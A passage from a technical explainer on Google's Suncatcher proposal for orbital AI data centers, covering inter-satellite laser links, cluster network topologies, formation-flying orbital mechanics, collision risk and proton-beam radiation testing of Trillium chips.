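That extra light lets one beam carry many wavelengths, or colors, a technique called dense wavelength-division multiplexing (DWDM). An optical filter at the far end separates them, much as a prism does.

Each stream would come from a coherent transceiver, a device that fiber networks already use. It varies the strength of the light wave and the timing of its peaks separately in each of two polarizations (directions in which the wave can vibrate), so each pulse can represent eight bits instead of one. The receiver needs more light, about 196 photons per bit, to tell so many similar signals apart.

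A 400-gigabit transceiver of this kind needs to receive about 10 microwatts of light. Twenty-four of them need 0.24 milliwatts and together carry 9.6 terabits per second. In the first version of the preprint, the total was 0.38 milliwatts because the assumed receiver was less sensitive. The 0.44 milliwatts that arrive at 300 kilometers are enough for either total, and if 0.24 milliwatts is sufficient, the link would work at up to about 400 kilometers.

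The 24 streams, spaced 100 gigahertz apart, take up half of the C-band, the range of wavelengths in which standard fiber equipment works best. The other half could carry traffic in the opposite direction. At a spacing of 75 gigahertz, 32 streams would fit into the same half and carry 12.8 terabits per second, as much as the link in the divided pod needs.

If 300 kilometers is close enough for a 10-terabit link, the need for more light doesn't explain why the satellites would fly within a kilometer of the cluster's center. Google's descriptions differ on how far apart the satellites can be. The first version of the preprint calls for satellites "hundreds of kilometers, or less" apart, while Beals writes of "kilometers or less" and of received power thousands of times higher than usual. One beam with 24 colors needs only about 150 times the 1.6 microwatts of a long-range link. A link would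 need thousands of times as much only if it combined a dozen or more such beams.

Delay is a better reason to fly closer. The time to deliver a message is

T = Q/R + d/c

where Q is the size of the message, R the data rate, d the distance and c the speed of light. *Low-Latency MoE Inference in Space Data Centers* applies this to a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many specialized parts and uses only a few of them for each token. In a cluster, one satellite acts as a gateway and sends intermediate results to the satellites that hold the right experts.

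Suppose such a model has 60 layers, and the results make one trip out and one back at each layer, or 120 trips for each token. For a batch of 1,000 users, each trip might carry 16 megabytes. Sending all the data takes 1.6 milliseconds at 9.6 terabits per second and about 150 milliseconds at 100 gigabits per second. The light's travel time adds less than a tenth of a millisecond if the satellites are 200 meters apart. At 300 kilometers it adds 120 milliseconds, which would limit each user to about eight tokens per second, however fast the chips were.

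At 10 kilometers, though, the travel time would be only 4 milliseconds, so a cluster many times wider than Google's example would still work well for this job. The main reason to space satellites a few hundred meters apart is to run several beams side by side.

### Several beams side by side

If two satellites are close enough, each can divide its 10-centimeter telescope area among several smaller lenses and send a separate beam from each, a technique called spatial multiplexing. All the beams can use the same 24 colors, as long as each lands on its own receiving lens without spilling onto the next.

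The link budget formula no longer works at such distances because it assumes that the beam has spread far beyond the receiving telescope. At 100 meters, it gives a received power of about 4,000 watts from a 5-watt laser. With 10-centimeter telescopes, the formula stops making sense at around 4 kilometers, where it implies that all the light arrives except the half that L removes.

At shorter range, the question is how narrow a beam can stay. Diffraction, the natural spreading of waves, forces a tightly focused beam to widen quickly and lets a wide beam stay nearly parallel for longer. The best compromise is to focus the beam so that it is narrowest halfway between the satellites. If its radius there is w, it widens by a factor of √2 over a distance of πw²/λ on either side. Two lenses at those points are 2πw²/λ apart, and the beam's radius at each lens is a = √2 · w. Substituting a for w gives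 the greatest distance for a given lens:

L = πa²/λ

L here is a length, not the loss in the link budget. The first version of the preprint gave the formula as 2πa²/λ, mistakenly using the radius at the lens instead of the smaller radius at the midpoint. That formula gave 10 kilometers for a single 10-centimeter beam, 2.5 kilometers for 4 beams and 150 meters for 64. The table uses the corrected formula and 9.6 terabits per second for each beam.

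| Beams within 10 cm | Width of each beam | Greatest distance | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 5 km | 9.6 Tbps |
| 2 × 2 | 5 cm | 1.25 km | 38 Tbps |
| 4 × 4 | 2.5 cm | 320 m | 154 Tbps |
| 8 × 8 | 1.25 cm | 80 m | 614 Tbps |

Neighboring satellites in Google's example are between about 100 and 200 meters apart during each orbit, so they could use 16 beams at all times. An 8 × 8 array wouldn't work even at their closest approach, though under the original formula it would have worked for only part of each orbit. The largest square grid that would work at 200 meters is 5 × 5, with almost no margin for imperfect lenses or aim.

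Halving the distance between satellites allows twice as many beams, because each lens then needs only half the area. But it is hard to see how a satellite of this size could use all that bandwidth, because the divided pod needs 12.8 terabits per link and 16 beams would supply 12 times as much.

The transceivers also need electricity, which the link budget doesn't include. A coherent 400-gigabit transceiver typically draws around 20 watts, so 24 of them draw nearly half a kilowatt at each end of a link. A satellite with links to four neighbors would use about 1.9 kilowatts for them, or 7 percent of a 28-kilowatt supply. With 16 beams to each neighbor, the transceivers would need 31 kilowatts, more than the satellite supplies.

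Simpler transceivers might reduce that. Long fiber routes often use coherent transceivers because they fit so much data into each color of light. But at 200 meters, nearly the whole beam reaches the other satellite's telescope, so half a milliwatt of laser light would be enough for 24 colors, instead of 5 watts. Designers could accept a lower data rate per color and use more beams, with cheaper electronics that use less power.

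### What the laboratory test covered

Google's team used off-the-shelf components and a single pair of transceivers for its bench test, which ran at 800 gigabits per second each way. Beals describes the test as the start of validating the approach, which seems fair.

The result matches the speed of one port on a Trillium chip and is about a twelfth of what one Suncatcher beam would carry. It shows that equipment made for glass fiber still works when the light leaves the fiber, crosses a gap and enters another fiber. This is an important step because the fiber's core is only about a hundredth of a millimeter wide.

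The test used only one pair of transceivers, so it could not show 24 colors sharing a telescope. It also did not include parallel beams, where light straying from one lens into the next would cause errors. Neither feature needs new physics, and the team could test both on the ground.

Equipment on a bench also stays still, unlike satellites in orbit. The October 2026 launch carried only one prototype, so the team has not yet shown that two of its satellites can find each other, hold a beam steady and exchange data at this speed.

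### Aiming at a moving neighbor

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a single 10-centimeter beam must be aimed to within about 1 microradian to stay within a tenth of its radius of a target 5 kilometers away. A microradian is the angle that a 1-millimeter object covers from a kilometer away. They note that commercial laser terminals already achieve this accuracy over thousands of kilometers.

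*From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence* (2026) is more pessimistic, stating that errors of microradians make a long-range beam miss completely. To prevent this, a terminal needs mirrors that correct the aim thousands of times a second. The danger seems exaggerated for a telescope the size of Google's. At 5,000 kilometers, an error of 1 microradian moves the beam by 5 meters, but the beam's radius there is 95 meters, so it would take an error of about 20 microradians to miss.

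Closer satellites can tolerate larger pointing errors. For a 4 × 4 array at 200 meters, a tenth of the beam's radius is 1.25 millimeters, which allows a pointing error of about 6 microradians. Unlike a single beam, an array also has to stay aligned in rotation, because the outer beams land off-center if one satellite twists relative to the other. It would take a twist of more than a degree to move them 1.25 millimeters.

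The neighbors also move. Viewed from a satellite that always faces the Sun, each neighbor in Google's example swings about 19 degrees to either side of its average direction twice per orbit. The relative speed is only about 10 centimeters per second, but if a mirror stopped tracking, a 2.5-centimeter beam would drift out of its 1.25-millimeter margin in about 12 milliseconds. The mirror must also cancel vibration from moving parts on board, such as a coolant pump or the spinning wheels that turn the satellite.

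Satellites may find it harder to locate each other initially at short range. A 10-centimeter error in a satellite's estimate of its neighbor's position hardly matters at 5,000 kilometers, where the beam is nearly 200 meters wide, but at 100 meters, a beam 2.5 centimeters wide would miss. The satellites would probably need a wider beacon beam or a camera to find each other before switching to the narrow laser beams.

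Suncatcher's satellites would rarely have to do this search, however, because they would keep the same neighbors for years. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* describes satellites that meet for a limited time and lose part of each meeting to the search. Its design also has a slow radio network, assumed to carry 1 to 100 megabits per second, that needs no precise aim. A similar backup in a Suncatcher cluster would let satellites coordinate a new search after losing a laser link.

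Because there is light to spare, a satellite could also make aiming easier by widening its beam to 5 meters at a distance of 200 meters. The receiving telescope would catch only one part in 2,500 of the light, but with a 5-watt laser this would still leave about 1 milliwatt after losses, four times what 24 colors need. The sender's aim could then be off by more than a meter. The receiver would still have to face the sender accurately to get the light into a fiber, and the wide beams would overlap, ruling out spatial multiplexing. The trade might still be worthwhile, because one beam already comes close to what a quarter of a pod needs.

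### Connecting the whole cluster

In a data center on Earth, chips and servers send much of their traffic through switches, machines that only direct data to its destination. *BIER-DC* (2026) points out that orbital data centers have no dedicated switches, so satellites with limited power must forward one another's data.

The simplest layout is a mesh, in which each satellite links only to its nearest neighbors. In a nine-by-nine mesh of 81 satellites, a message between two random satellites would take six hops on average, and one between opposite corners would take 16. Only nine links would cross the middle of the cluster. At 9.6 terabits per second each, they would give each of the roughly 40 satellites on either side about 2 terabits per second for traffic to the other half.

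In a flat mesh, links near the center become congested because so many routes pass through them, and larger clusters make this worse. Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, calculate that the average number of hops and the total capacity of the links between the mesh's two halves both grow with the square root of the number of satellites. A cluster with four times as many satellites thus has only twice that capacity, while messages take twice as many hops on average. Pénot and Balakrishnan conclude that a mesh is poorly suited to large data centers in orbit.

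One proposed alternative is a Clos network, a layered arrangement of switches common in data centers on Earth. Some satellites would carry mostly laser terminals and act as switches, while the rest would do the computing. In the three-layer version, each computing satellite needs links to only two switches. With enough switches, any half of the computing satellites can communicate with the other half at full speed.

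The drawback is the number of satellites that do no computing. In a full network with L layers (three or more) and k links on each switching satellite, the share left for computing is

k / (k + 4L − 6)

With 12 links per switch, three layers can connect at most 54 satellites, so a cluster of 81 needs four layers. By this formula, only about 55 percent of the satellites, or around 44 of the 81, would do computing. With 16 links per switch, three layers would be enough, and the share would rise to 73 percent, or about 59 satellites. Trimming a full network to exactly 81 satellites would change these numbers somewhat. Each switching satellite also has to be launched and needs its own solar panels and thrusters.

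Lasers also need a clear line of sight. Pénot and Balakrishnan simulated the satellites' motion over a full orbit and marked every pair that another satellite would come between at some point. They then searched by computer for a way to assign the roles that kept all the necessary links clear. For networks of three or more layers, the search succeeded in every case they tried, with clusters from 500 meters to 2 kilometers in radius and satellites up to 30 meters across. They used their own formations rather than Google's. In their flat design, the whole cluster turns like a wheel, so the distance between any two satellites never changes, which would also make aiming easier.

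Many links in a Clos network run across the cluster instead of between neighbors, which loses much of the benefit of flying close together. In a cluster with a radius of 1 kilometer, these links can be up to 2 kilometers long. A 10-centimeter telescope can fit four parallel beams at distances up to 1.25 kilometers but only one beyond that, while a mesh could use 16 on every link. Designers would have to choose between a few long, direct links and many short ones with far more capacity.

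The mesh may be less of a problem for Google than Pénot and Balakrishnan suggest. A Trillium pod is also a grid in which chips exchange data directly with their neighbors, and Google's software already divides AI models to suit that pattern. A mesh of satellites mainly lacks the pod's connections between opposite edges. Each of these could be a single beam across the 2 kilometers, if no other satellite blocked it.

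Some traffic has to go from one satellite to many, for instance when every satellite needs a copy of a new model. Sending 80 separate copies of a 100-gigabyte model from one satellite over a single 9.6-terabit link would take almost 7 seconds. If other satellites duplicated the data along the way, the first could send it just once, in less than a tenth of a second. *BIER-DC* proposes a way to do this between whole data centers in orbit. Each data center gets a short identifier, and the network routes data by these identifiers instead of keeping track of individual satellites and links.

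Optical fiber would avoid the problems of aiming lasers, but it requires a physical connection between the computers, and Google's satellites would not be tethered together. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* describes a design that combines fiber with lasers. Its router nodes use lasers to reach Earth and other data centers, and they form a hierarchy that lets thousands of chips work as a single cluster.

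## Keeping 81 satellites in formation within one kilometer

Each satellite in a Suncatcher cluster would circle Earth on its own orbit at about 7.5 kilometers per second, with no physical connection to the others. The cluster stays together only if all the orbits take exactly the same time. If they do, the satellites need almost no thrust to stay close. Any mismatch makes them drift apart and, with neighbors 100 meters away, could also make them collide.

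### Motion relative to a circular orbit

Engineers describe a formation from the viewpoint of a point that moves along a circular orbit, in this case the center of the cluster. Let x be a satellite's height above that point, y its distance ahead along the track, and z its distance to the side of the orbital plane. If these distances are tiny compared with the orbit, and the only force is the gravity of a perfectly round Earth, the satellite obeys the Hill–Clohessy–Wiltshire equations:

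ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x

ÿ = −2nẋ

z̈ = −n²z

One dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. The symbol n is the rate at which the center circles Earth, about 0.00107 radians per second at 650 kilometers. The terms with 2n appear because the viewpoint turns once per orbit. The term 3n²x appears because gravity weakens with height, so a satellite above the center tends to move farther up.

The equations have an exact solution. A satellite's height and its sideways position both swing back and forth once per orbit. Its position along the track swings too, but it also contains a term that grows steadily with time:

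−(6nx₀ + 3ẏ₀)t

Here x₀ and ẏ₀ are the height and the along-track speed at the start. The drift disappears if ẏ₀ = −2nx₀. A satellite that starts 100 meters above the center, for example, must move backward relative to it at 21 centimeters per second. This condition gives the satellite's orbit the same average size as the center's, and orbits of the same size take the same time. The satellite then follows a closed path around the center:

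x = A cos(nt + α), y = −2A sin(nt + α)

A sets the size of the path, and α sets the starting point. The path is always an ellipse twice as long as it is high.

The condition leaves little room for error. A satellite that moves one millimeter per second too fast along the track drifts backward about 260 meters a day, because the extra speed lifts it into a larger orbit that takes longer to complete. An orbit that averages one meter too high causes a drift of nearly 140 meters a day.

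### One satellite through one orbit

Consider the satellite at the front edge of Google's example, which starts 1,000 meters ahead of the center and at the same height.

| Time | Position relative to the center | Motion relative to the center |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1,000 m ahead | Rising at 0.54 m/s |
| 24 minutes | 500 m above | Falling back at 1.07 m/s |
| 49 minutes | 1,000 m behind | Sinking at 0.54 m/s |
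| 73 minutes | 500 m below | Moving ahead at 1.07 m/s |
| 98 minutes | 1,000 m ahead | Rising at 0.54 m/s |

Seen from Earth, the satellite follows a very slightly oval orbit, with its highest point 500 meters above the orbit of the formation's center and its lowest point 500 meters below. Without firing a thruster, it slows as it rises, so the center overtakes it, then speeds up as it sinks and catches up.

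### How the 81 satellites fit together

The other satellites travel around ellipses of the same shape but different sizes. They start in a grid in the orbital plane, spaced 200 meters apart along the track and 100 meters apart in height. Exactly 81 points of this grid fit into an ellipse 2 kilometers long and 1 kilometer high, which is why Google's example has 81 satellites.

In a drawing of the cluster with all along-track distances halved, the ellipse would become a circle and the grid would turn inside it like a wheel, once per orbit. Satellites that start as neighbors therefore remain neighbors, but the real distances between them change. Two satellites 200 meters apart along the track are 100 meters apart in height a quarter of an orbit later, and 200 meters apart again after another quarter. Diagonal neighbors vary between 141 and 283 meters apart. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*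 (2026), a study of splitting AI models across satellites, gives the spacing as 100 to 300 meters, which is consistent with these figures if it includes diagonal neighbors.

The cluster's shape goes through two cycles per orbit. After half an orbit, every satellite has moved to the position another satellite held on the opposite side of the center, so the grid looks the same as it did at the start. Each satellite returns to its own position after a full orbit.

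The software company a.i. solutions entered these starting positions and speeds into its orbit simulator, FreeFlyer, and got the same pattern. This is a useful check on the geometry, but the company published no figures for how far the satellites drift when the simulation includes other forces.

### Why the number grows with the square of the radius

A flat cluster with radius R and minimum spacing d holds about (π/4)(R/d)² satellites. For a radius of 1 kilometer and a spacing of 100 meters, the formula gives 79, close to the 81 in the design. Doubling the radius at the same spacing quadruples the number of satellites that fit.

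Gravity prevents stacking several such layers side by side to fit far more satellites. By the third equation, a satellite to one side of the orbital plane accelerates back toward it, crosses it, and reaches the other side half an orbit later. Holding a satellite 100 meters to one side would take constant thrust, adding up to a velocity change of about 3.6 kilometers per second every year, nearly half its orbital speed.

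Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that collecting more sunlight than the square law permits would generally require forces other than gravity, such as electromagnets. *Power-Efficiency and Scalability Analysis of Magnetically-Actuated Satellite Swarms via Convex Optimization* (2026) examines magnetically controlled swarms, which still start from orbits that are stable without control. Magnets work best at close range because the force between two coils falls with the fourth power of the distance.

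Pénot and Balakrishnan found room for more satellites using gravity alone. In their flat design, each satellite also swings sideways, in step with its height, by √3 times as much. The cluster then lies in a plane tilted 60 degrees from the orbital plane, and the distance of each satellite from the center is

√(A² cos² + 3A² cos² + 4A² sin²) = 2A

where the sines and cosines are those of nt + α. The distance never changes, so every ellipse becomes a circle. The cluster can fill a whole disk instead of an ellipse with half the area. Neighbors no longer need 200 meters in one direction to be sure of 100 in the other, and a hexagonal grid packs them a little more tightly still. Together these changes fit 367 satellites into the same 1-kilometer radius, about four and a half times Google's number. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never claimed that their layout was the densest possible, and they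 chose a square grid mainly because it is easier to describe.

Pénot and Balakrishnan also stack tilted planes one behind another along the orbit, so the number of satellites grows with the cube of the cluster's radius. At a spacing of 100 meters, this design holds more satellites than their flat one once the cluster's radius exceeds about 1.35 kilometers. But the sunlight reaching a cluster grows only with the square of its width, so the satellites eventually shade one another. In the stacked design, shading begins when each satellite's radius reaches 3 meters, compared with 19 meters for the tilted disk and 50 meters for Google's layout. A Starlink v2 mini measures about 15 meters from its center to the tip of its panels.

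The tilted disk would also lose some sunlight near one solstice. Pénot and Balakrishnan assume that the Sun always stands 8 degrees from the perpendicular to the orbital plane, which is correct around the equinoxes, but the angle reaches 31 degrees near that solstice. The Sun would then shine almost exactly along the disk once per orbit, and satellites at the front would shade those behind them. Tilting the disk in the right direction would make the worst shading occur in Earth's shadow, where the panels produce no power anyway, but some shading would remain before and after.

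### What Earth's bulge does to the cluster

The number that describes Earth's equatorial bulge, J2, is about 0.00108, as *Rings in the Sky* (2026) gives it in an analysis of how orbital data centers would affect astronomy. The bulge turns the plane of an orbit at the rate

−(3/2) · J2 · n · (R_E/a)² · cos i

where R_E is Earth's radius at the equator, a is the radius of the orbit and i is the orbit's tilt from the equator. At 650 kilometers and 98 degrees, the plane turns once a year, as a dawn–dusk orbit requires.

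The bulge also pulls slightly differently on satellites in different parts of the cluster. Most of this difference only pushes the satellites back and forth during each orbit, so the thrusters need to correct only the slow drift that is left over. Canceling the whole difference at every moment would require about 100 meters per second of delta-v (the total change of speed that the thrusters must supply) a year for an outer satellite.

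Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reduce this drift by making the cluster slightly taller, with an axis ratio of 2:1.0037 instead of 2:1. The outermost satellite then rises 501.85 meters above the center instead of 500. Correcting the remaining drift requires velocity changes totaling less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer between a satellite and the reference orbit. Over five years, that is at most 15 meters per second for a satellite at the edge. If the satellite weighed 575 kilograms, like a Starlink v2 mini, and had an electric thruster with an exhaust speed of 15 kilometers per second, it would use about 0.6 kilograms of propellant.

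The team calls its calculation simplistic, but the low figure makes sense for a flat cluster, because all the orbits have the same tilt and the bulge turns them together. In Pénot and Balakrishnan's disk, satellites at the edge swing up to 866 meters out of the center's orbital plane, and some of their orbits differ in tilt from the center's by 0.007 degrees. By the formula above, the planes of those orbits would drift about a third of a degree from the center's in a year. Preventing this would take about 41 meters per second annually, more than ten times Google's figure.

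Pénot and Balakrishnan treat Earth as perfectly round, so they do not account for this propellant use. It would not rule out their design, because the same electric thruster would need only about 8 kilograms of propellant over five years. A designer would have to weigh the extra propellant and the winter shading against room for 286 more satellites.

### Thin air and the pressure of sunlight

A little air remains at 650 kilometers, and it slows each satellite by

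½ρv² · C_D · A/m

In this formula, ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C_D a number that depends on the satellite's shape, A the area that faces forward, and m the mass. *Closed-form Optimal Propulsive-Differential Drag Control for Large Reconfigurations of Spacecraft Swarms* (2026) uses the same relation to plan maneuvers. Differential drag, the difference in drag between two satellites, pulls the cluster apart. If all satellites slowed down equally, the cluster would sink as a whole. According to *Robust Closed-form Framework for Drag-Propulsive Control of Formation Flight* (2026), some difference in drag is almost always present, even between identically built spacecraft, because they rarely point in exactly the same direction.

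Suppose a 575-kilogram satellite flies with its panels edge-on to the air, so that only 5 square meters face forward, and the air density is 10⁻¹³ kilograms per cubic meter. (The real density varies more than tenfold with the Sun's activity.) With a C_D of 2.2, canceling drag takes a velocity change of about 1.7 meters per second a year, and canceling a 5 percent difference in drag between two satellites takes less than a tenth of that. Without correction, though, that difference moves the satellites 30 meters relative to each other in the first day and 100 meters in less than two days, because the drift grows with the square of time. Drag therefore hardly affects how much propellant a satellite must carry, but the satellites must keep correcting their positions.

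They would also have to point accurately. With 105 square meters of panel, a tilt of one degree adds about 1.8 square meters to the area facing forward and raises the drag by more than a third. Panels that turned to follow the low winter Sun would create far more drag, with up to about 55 square meters facing forward at some points of the orbit.

This sensitivity could also be useful. *Closed-form Optimal Solutions for Propulsive-Differential Drag Control of Spacecraft Swarms* (2026) points out that a spacecraft can control drag by turning, but can't control the pull of Earth's bulge that way. A Suncatcher satellite that turned its panels by one degree would lose almost no sunlight and could cancel the 5 percent difference several times over, without using propellant. *Robust Closed-form Framework for Drag-Propulsive Control of Formation Flight* leaves out limits on pointing, but a Suncatcher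 satellite must keep its panels toward the Sun and its telescopes on its neighbors, which would limit its freedom to turn.

In this estimate, sunlight pushes on the panels with a force of roughly half a millinewton, about 15 times the force of air drag. It matters less than drag because it pushes mostly at right angles to the orbital plane, which shifts the whole orbit only about 0.7 meters to the side. Near the solstice, part of the push lies in the plane and slowly changes the orbit's shape. But sunlight pushes on all the satellites, so a 5 percent difference in the push on two of them would alter their relative path by less than 3 meters a day.

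### Simulating the orbits to a centimeter

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the Hill–Clohessy–Wiltshire equations to find promising formations. They then computed the corrections for Earth's equatorial bulge with a simulation that moves the satellites forward in short time steps and recalculates the forces on them at each step. They wanted positions accurate to a centimeter in orbits on the order of 10 million meters across, so every number had to be correct to at least nine digits.

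Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps almost 16 digits, so each step of a simulation adds a small rounding error. These errors build up if there are too many steps, but a simulation with too few doesn't capture how the forces change along the way. The team used DOP853, an eighth-order Runge–Kutta method from the free software library SciPy. Runge–Kutta methods calculate the acceleration at several points within each step and combine the results so that most of the error cancels. In an eighth-order method, halving the step reduces the total error by a factor of about 2⁸, or 256. The reduction is only about 16-fold in a common fourth-order method, which therefore needs many more steps for the same accuracy.

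The centimeter accuracy applies only to the mathematics. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues acknowledge that real satellites may depart from their simplified model by much more. For instance, an uncorrected difference in drag would cause a position error of more than a centimeter within about half an hour.

Beals also describes a differentiable model written in JAX, a Google programming library. The model predicts where the satellites will go and calculates how each prediction would change if a starting position or speed were slightly different. An optimizer can use these calculations to adjust all 81 orbits together. Beals concludes that satellites a few hundred meters apart will probably need only modest maneuvers to stay in formation.

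### Steering the cluster

A controller has to measure where the satellites are, predict where they are heading, and decide which thrusters to fire. In the abstract of the preprint's first version, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues promise to use high-precision machine-learning models for this job, but the paper explains only the orbit simulations. A cross-reference to further work on orbits leads to the section on launch costs, which suggests that a passage is missing. Without it, readers can't tell how the controller would work or how well it has performed.

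*Adaptive Relative Orbit Control Considering Laser Ablation Uncertainty* (Isobe, Yoshimura et al., 2026) suggests how machine learning could help. The researchers simulated a spacecraft circling a piece of debris at an altitude of 450 kilometers, on an ellipse reaching 60 meters along the track and 30 meters in height. The debris had about 11 times as much surface area per kilogram, so drag kept pulling the two apart. A conventional controller, which reacts to errors in position and speed, held the formation but left a constant offset. The researchers then added Gaussian process regression, which learned how the drag varied with the position in the orbit and the direction of the Sun. This let the controller cancel most of the drag as it arose and follow the ellipse more closely, though it overshot when the drag peaked.

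The method suits Suncatcher because drag follows a similar pattern on every orbit. But Isobe and colleagues simulated only two objects, and in a cluster of 81, every correction changes a satellite's distance to several neighbors. In the drag test, they also assumed a thruster that could vary its force smoothly.

Measurement may be the harder part. To keep a satellite from drifting more than 10 meters a day, its along-track speed relative to the cluster must be measured to within about 0.04 millimeters per second. Two satellites can compare GPS signals to find their relative position to within centimeters, and tracking that position over a full orbit reveals much smaller speeds than a single reading could. The laser links could help by timing how long light takes to travel between satellites.

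The satellites also have to get into formation after launch. A satellite that leaves its rocket with an along-track speed error of one centimeter per second drifts 2.6 kilometers in a day. *Probabilistic Connectivity Analysis of Recursive Satellite Release for Formation Initialization* (2026) examines how accurately a large swarm has to release its members one after another. In its simulations, the required accuracy levels off beyond a certain swarm size. If that holds for Suncatcher, engineers could check whether a release is safe by looking at a small group of neighboring satellites instead of the whole cluster.

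### A dead satellite among close neighbors

If a satellite lost power and began to tumble, its panels would present an average of about 50 square meters to the air, ten times as much as before. At the density assumed above, it would move 100 meters from its place in a little over three hours. A thruster stuck firing with a force of 0.1 newtons would push a 575-kilogram satellite that far off course in less than 20 minutes.

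Google's flat layout gives little protection when a satellite fails. All the satellites share one plane, so one that drifts along the track passes straight through the grid. The panels span 30 meters and the rows are only 100 meters apart, so it could easily hit another satellite. The working satellites would have to move aside, which takes little propellant. A sideways push of about 5 centimeters per second carries a satellite 50 meters out of the plane within 24 minutes. But the satellites must first detect the failure and coordinate their movements.

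A collision between satellites in the cluster would probably be gentle by the standards of space. The relative speed of neighboring satellites varies between about 11 and 21 centimeters per second over an orbit. At the higher speed, a 575-kilogram satellite has about 13 joules of kinetic energy, as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar dropped from 1.3 meters. Satellites from distant parts of the cluster might meet at around one meter per second. A collision at that speed could break panels and knock both satellites out of position, which might lead to further collisions, but it would not shatter them as a hit by outside debris could.

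A safer design would keep satellites apart even when nobody controls them. *Unified Relative Orbital Element Framework for Eccentric Formation Flying* (2026) builds on the common method of separating orbits in height and to the side, so that drift along the track can't cause a collision. Because a small error in the size of an orbit makes the drift grow with time, designers add extra clearance. In one of the paper's cases, near-circular orbits keep at least 700 meters of separation after this allowance. In Google's design, the total distance between neighboring satellites is as little as 100 meters.

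Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention that sideways motion could make the cluster safer, but they don't work out an example. In one simple version, each satellite would swing sideways by half its distance along the track. Seen from directly in front, the cluster would look like a rotating square grid, with any two satellites always at least 100 meters apart. A dead satellite could therefore drift the length of the cluster without hitting another. If it tumbled, it would sink about 50 meters before leaving the cluster, which would take up to about 15 hours, so 30-meter satellites would still clear one another.

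Such a cluster would be slightly larger than Google's, reaching about 1,120 meters from the center. Its satellites would need propellant mainly to counter the effect of Earth's bulge, which would distort the pattern because the orbits would no longer all have the same tilt. At the edge, this would take a velocity change of up to about 30 meters per second a year, or some 6 kilograms of propellant over five years with the electric thruster described earlier. That is about 1 percent of the satellite's weight, a small amount given that the cluster could survive the failure of a member.

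*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* objects more broadly to free-flying swarms. It argues that a chain of computers on tethers is much easier to deploy, move and bring down, and that a swarm with millions of members could overwhelm the people on the ground who must prevent collisions. That workload is a good reason not to steer each satellite from the ground, and a stuck thruster would leave too little time to do so anyway. It is a weaker objection to a swarm that steers itself, provided the software works.

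### Formations that have already flown

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that their cluster would be larger and much tighter than any constellation so far, but pairs of satellites have flown just as close. The German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X have worked together since 2010, often only a few hundred meters apart, on orbits offset vertically and sideways. In 2014 the small Canadian satellites CanX-4 and CanX-5 flew in formation at distances from 1 kilometer down to 50 meters. Europe's two Proba-3 spacecraft, launched in December 2024, line up 150 meters apart with millimeter precision, but they do so in the high part of a very elongated orbit, where Earth's gravity disturbs them less.

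Larger groups have flown farther apart. *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms* (2026) cites flight results from Starling, a NASA swarm of four shoebox-sized satellites that launched in 2023 and flew many kilometers apart. It also cites SWARM-EX, a planned formation of three. A cluster of 81 satellites contains 3,240 pairs, any of which could collide if enough went wrong.

Google hasn't yet flown even one pair of satellites, and Xinhua's *Google launches satellite carrying AI chips to test performance in space* (2026) describes linked satellites as a future possibility.

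If tight formations proved too risky, satellites could follow one another around a single orbit. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* considers gaps of 100 to 1,000 kilometers, which would put 441 satellites on one orbit at the smallest gap and 44 at the largest. A position error of a few hundred meters would hardly matter at those distances, but the satellites would lose the parallel laser beams and short delays that close flight allows.

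## What radiation does to the chips

A data center on the ground has about ten tonnes of air above every square meter, which absorbs most of the radiation arriving from space. Suncatcher's satellites would orbit at 650 kilometers, above nearly all of that air. Earth's magnetic field deflects some of the radiation, but it also traps fast protons and electrons in belts around the planet, and the satellites would cross the lowest part of the inner belt several times a day.

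Radiation can wear out a chip over years or instantly cause a calculation error. Google's tests suggest that its chips would last well beyond a five-year mission before radiation wore them out. Calculation errors are a bigger concern, especially those that error checks miss.

### Slow damage and sudden faults

A chip's transistors contain thin layers of insulator. A charged particle that crosses one of these layers knocks electrons loose. Most of the electrons escape, but some of the positive charge they leave behind stays trapped. As this charge builds up, transistors start to switch at the wrong voltage, or leak current when they should be off. The total ionizing dose is the amount of radiation a chip has absorbed over its life, measured in rads. One rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram of material, and rad(Si) means the material is silicon.

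Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect electronics in Suncatcher's orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over five years. A person who received 750 rad all at once would probably die. That much aluminum stops nearly all the electrons in the radiation belts. The radiation that gets through is mostly fast protons, along with galactic cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from beyond the solar system. The team took the 150 rad estimate from earlier research on small satellites, though *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes it as something Google observed in its test.

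A single event effect is a fault that one particle causes immediately. The particle leaves a dense trail of loose charge, which can flip a stored bit or upset a calculation in progress. Protons usually do this indirectly, by hitting a silicon nucleus and producing heavier fragments that leave the trail. Most of these faults do no lasting damage, but some crash the chip until it restarts. For many years, newer generations of chips tended to be less sensitive to these faults. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite research showing that the improvement does not continue beyond the 5-nanometer generation, so Google can't count on future chips being less sensitive.

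### A Trillium chip in a proton beam

Engineers have used ordinary commercial electronics in space before, for instance on NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, but AI chips are much larger and have far more computing power. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their radiation test as the first published for such a chip.

The team took a standard Trillium system and its AMD host server to the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory at UC Davis, where a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, produced a beam of 67 million electronvolt (MeV) protons. The beam was 8 centimeters wide, enough to cover both the processor and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it. The chips could not run at full power without their main heat sink, so the beam came from the other side. It passed through a millimeter of aluminum casing, a smaller heat sink and the circuit board to reach the silicon. The team used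 film that darkens under radiation to confirm that most of the protons got through.

The chip ran three kinds of software in the beam. Memory tests wrote patterns to the HBM, read them back, logged any errors and kept running. Compute tests used the multiplication circuits heavily and the HBM little. The third kind was a realistic workload, a transformer, which is the type of neural network behind most language models. The compute tests and the transformer stopped at the first significant error, so each of their runs gave the dose the chip had absorbed by then.

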